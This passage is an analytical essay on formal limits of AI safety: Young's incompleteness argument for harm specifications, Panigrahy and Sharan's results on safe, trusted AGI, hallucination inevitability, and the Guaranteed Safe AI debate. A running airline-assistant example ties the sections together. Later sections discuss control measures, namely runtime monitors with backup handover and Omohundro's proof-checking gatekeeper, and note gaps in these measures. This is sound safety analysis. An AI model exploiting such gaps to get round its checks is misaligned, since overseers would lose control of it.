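The proof is by contradiction. Because O is external, it contains information that the specification lacks. But a complete specification would require I(O;I) = H(O), which means it would contain all the information in O. Therefore, no specification is complete.

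The proof relies on the word "external", which is ambiguous. The difference between H(O) and I(O;I) is the uncertainty about O that remains after somebody consults the specification. If "external" means that O contains information missing from the specification, some uncertainty does remain, but then the proof assumes its conclusion. If it means only that something outside the specification determines O, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin in one room and writes the result on a card in another. The coin is external to the card, yet H(O) and I(O;I) are both 1 bit. The airline's refund rules are likewise external to its assistant, but a complete copy of them would leave no uncertainty about what they say.

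Young proposes to test the theorem by measuring how much people disagree about harm. In Young's example, people's labels for 1,000 medical triage cases have an entropy of 0.8 bits, and the system's predictions capture 0.4 bits. That result would show that this system is incomplete, but not that every system must be. The inequality also becomes I(O;I) ≤ H(O) in this passage, which holds for any O and I, so no measurement could refute it.

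An entropy of 0.8 bits, roughly what results when 24% of the labels are "harmful", can also arise in two very different ways. The labellers may all agree on every case and find 24% of the cases harmful, in which case a good enough rule could capture all 0.8 bits. Or they may split 24 to 76 on every case, and then a rule that looks only at the case can't capture any of it.

The argument has some force in this second situation. When people disagree about the same case, no rule that gives one verdict can match them all. Young describes a hospital that can treat either one patient with severe injuries or five with moderate ones. One doctor may want to minimise the worst harm to any patient, and another the total harm. The hospital can choose one of these aims and write a rule for it. Young could fairly object that the hospital has then specified its policy rather than harm, but this is also true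 when a hospital writes a policy for human doctors.

The paper adds three conjectures about words with more than one possible meaning: no formal system can guarantee that it follows the intended meaning, no agent can fully trust its own criteria, and no finite amount of learning can capture the meaning. The paper argues for the first by inferring I(O;I) < H(O) from H(O) > 0, but the coin is a counterexample to that inference too.

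Even if the theorem were true, it would not count against partial specifications. Young measures the quality of a specification by the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) and calls systems with a higher ratio better aligned. Suppose an assistant could say 100 sentences, 24 of them harmful. A specification that allows only 40 sentences known to be harmless blocks every harmful one. Its ratio is about 0.27, because it doesn't separate the harmful from the harmless among the 60 it blocks. A specification that labels every sentence wrongly allows exactly the 24 harmful sentences but has a ratio of 1, because reversing its labels gives the right ones.

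So a specification can be very incomplete in this sense and still prevent all the harm. But it also blocks 36 harmless sentences, which brings the assistant closer to the one that obeys every rule by saying nothing. Somebody also has to know which 40 sentences are harmless, and that can change. Young gives the example of a robot that follows all its rules but causes psychological harm, a kind of harm its designers had not listed. The paper's advice to build systems that act cautiously under uncertainty and to reassess them regularly is sensible and doesn't need the theorem.

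### A system that never makes a false claim

A stronger proof concerns truth instead of harm. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use four definitions:

- An AI system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains.
- It is *safe* if it never makes a false claim.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

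One paper proves that no system can be safe, trusted and as capable as a human. A safe and trusted system fails on some problems in checking programs, planning and finding routes through a network, although a human can solve them with a short proof.

In the simplest case, the system A always finishes its work and always gives the same answer to the same question. Its task is to say whether a given program always stops. The troublesome program works like this:

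1. Ask A whether this very program always stops.
2. If A answers that it does, run forever.
3. If A gives any other reply, stop.

If A answers that the program stops, the program runs forever and the answer is false. A safe system therefore never gives that answer, and the program always stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to the right answer, which A can't give.

A customer could try the same trick on the airline's assistant by asking, "Is it true that you won't answer yes to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so a truthful assistant has to abstain. A bystander who trusts the assistant can then correctly say "yes".

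Another program could give the same answer as the bystander, and somebody could write a similar question for the bystander, so the bystander isn't necessarily cleverer. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't mean to show that human reasoning is superior. They also explain that retraining doesn't remove the limit, because a new system that solves the old problem faces a new program that refers to the new system.

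The definition of safety allows the system to abstain, so an assistant that always abstains is safe. This greatly limits what the theorem implies for "do not hallucinate". The theorem only rules out an assistant that is perfectly truthful and can also answer everything a human can. The airline needs answers about fares and refunds, and nothing in the proof suggests that a truthful assistant couldn't give them.

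Suppose instead that the airline accepts false claims in 1% of answers. A still can't answer the question about the troublesome program correctly, because giving any answer makes that answer wrong, but one wrong answer may fit within the 1%. The bystander's proof no longer works, because it assumed A is never wrong.

Panigrahy and Sharan study a weaker kind of safety that applies to each program separately. If a system answers "it stops" in a share p of its attempts at a program, the program's true chance of stopping must be within 0.25 of p, and the same goes for "it doesn't stop". For any such system that always finishes its work, they construct a program that stops with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains. An assistant can keep its error rate over all its answers within 1%, or be calibrated in the long run, without meeting this requirement.

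The limit also holds for finite problems. For a network of any size T, there is a question about whether one point can be reached from another. A safe and trusted system can't answer this question in much less than T steps, although the answer has a short proof. The paper acknowledges that these are worst cases and that a system could still solve a great many interesting problems. It also speculates that questions which refer back to the system may become less far-fetched as systems become more general.

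### Is hallucination inevitable?

Panigrahy and Sharan cite an older paper, *Hallucination is inevitable* by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), for the claim that hallucination is unavoidable in a certain formal model. The standard computability argument for such a claim starts with a list of programs that answer every question with yes or no. It then constructs a set of true answers that contradicts the first program on question 1, the second on question 2, and so on:

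| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Program 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Program 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| True answer | No | Yes | No |

Every program on the list gets at least one answer wrong, however long the list is. If hallucinating means giving an answer that differs from the truth, they all hallucinate.

In this argument, the truth is chosen after the programs are listed, so it shows that no list contains a correct program for every possible truth. The argument doesn't rule out a program that stores all of an airline's refund rules and answers every question about them correctly, because the airline has only one set of rules.

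A stronger form of the argument uses one fixed set of correct answers. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops. A program that answers all such questions must get infinitely many wrong, because a list of corrections could fix any finite number of errors. A general-purpose assistant that always answers will therefore be wrong about some questions that users could actually ask.

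Both forms require an answer to every question, or count "I don't know" as an error. If a program may abstain, as Kalai and colleagues' penalties for wrong answers assume, it can avoid false answers by declining. Neither form establishes how often errors must occur, and infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all answers, or concern questions that no customer asks. "Hallucination is inevitable" is therefore a reason not to promise correct answers to everything, but it doesn't justify an airline tolerating an invented refund rule.

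### Narrow properties as the real target

The dispute among AI safety researchers on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong is more about practice than theorems. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) collects the main objections. One is that proofs cover a model of the world, not the world itself. For example, engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but their proofs did not cover the landing. Another is that an open world always contains situations missing from the model.

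Small errors in the world model also add up, as labelling errors do over a long conversation. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, if the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only about 37% confidence.

Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be cautious rather than exact. A model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature. If the model allows for everything that could really happen, a proof about the model also holds for the world. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

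Ammann suggests handling the remaining errors with a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a simple backup system when they differ. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still take over safely a couple of steps ahead. The airline's equivalent would be to hand the conversation to a staff member, which works only if the handover comes before the false claim.

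Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted, calls the proposal "vaporware" and doesn't believe anyone can build cautious models that are both true and informative. A model that allows for everything is always true, but it can't be used to prove anything. He also thinks a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is.

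His best argument is that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains, leaving out natural language, when they explain why the work is feasible, but about current or near-future AI in general when they explain why it is urgent. Ammann's reply partly confirms this. Ammann recommends the approach for electricity grids and supply chains, and says of chatbots that "formally specifying safety seems intractable", yet also aims to address AI systems that might manipulate the people who talk to them. A commenter asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology, and neither Ammann's post nor *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of human behaviour, but little may be provable if that range is wide enough to be safe.

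Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the clearest defence of narrow targets. He wants a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world. However complicated the system is, it must supply a proof with each output, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof, which takes little computation. For machines that make DNA, he proposes that a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and that the gatekeeper reject everything else. The proof then only has to show that a sequence is on the list, and the board is left with the difficult question of which sequences are dangerous.

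This answers critics who think a guarantee would require simulating the human body. But they had some reason to expect a bolder claim, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also describes a system that verifies whether any given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a limit, which does require a model of how molecules cause disease.

An airline could build a gatekeeper that only lets its assistant use sentences from a list of a few hundred approved by the airline's lawyers. No labeller would have to judge whether a page supports claim b, because the gatekeeper would only compare text. The airline could then prove that its assistant never says anything the lawyers haven't approved. The lawyers could still approve a false sentence, and the assistant could still choose a true one that misleads in context, such as a sentence about refunds for a different type of ticket. The assistant would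 also lose the ability to answer in its own words, which is the main reason for using a language model.
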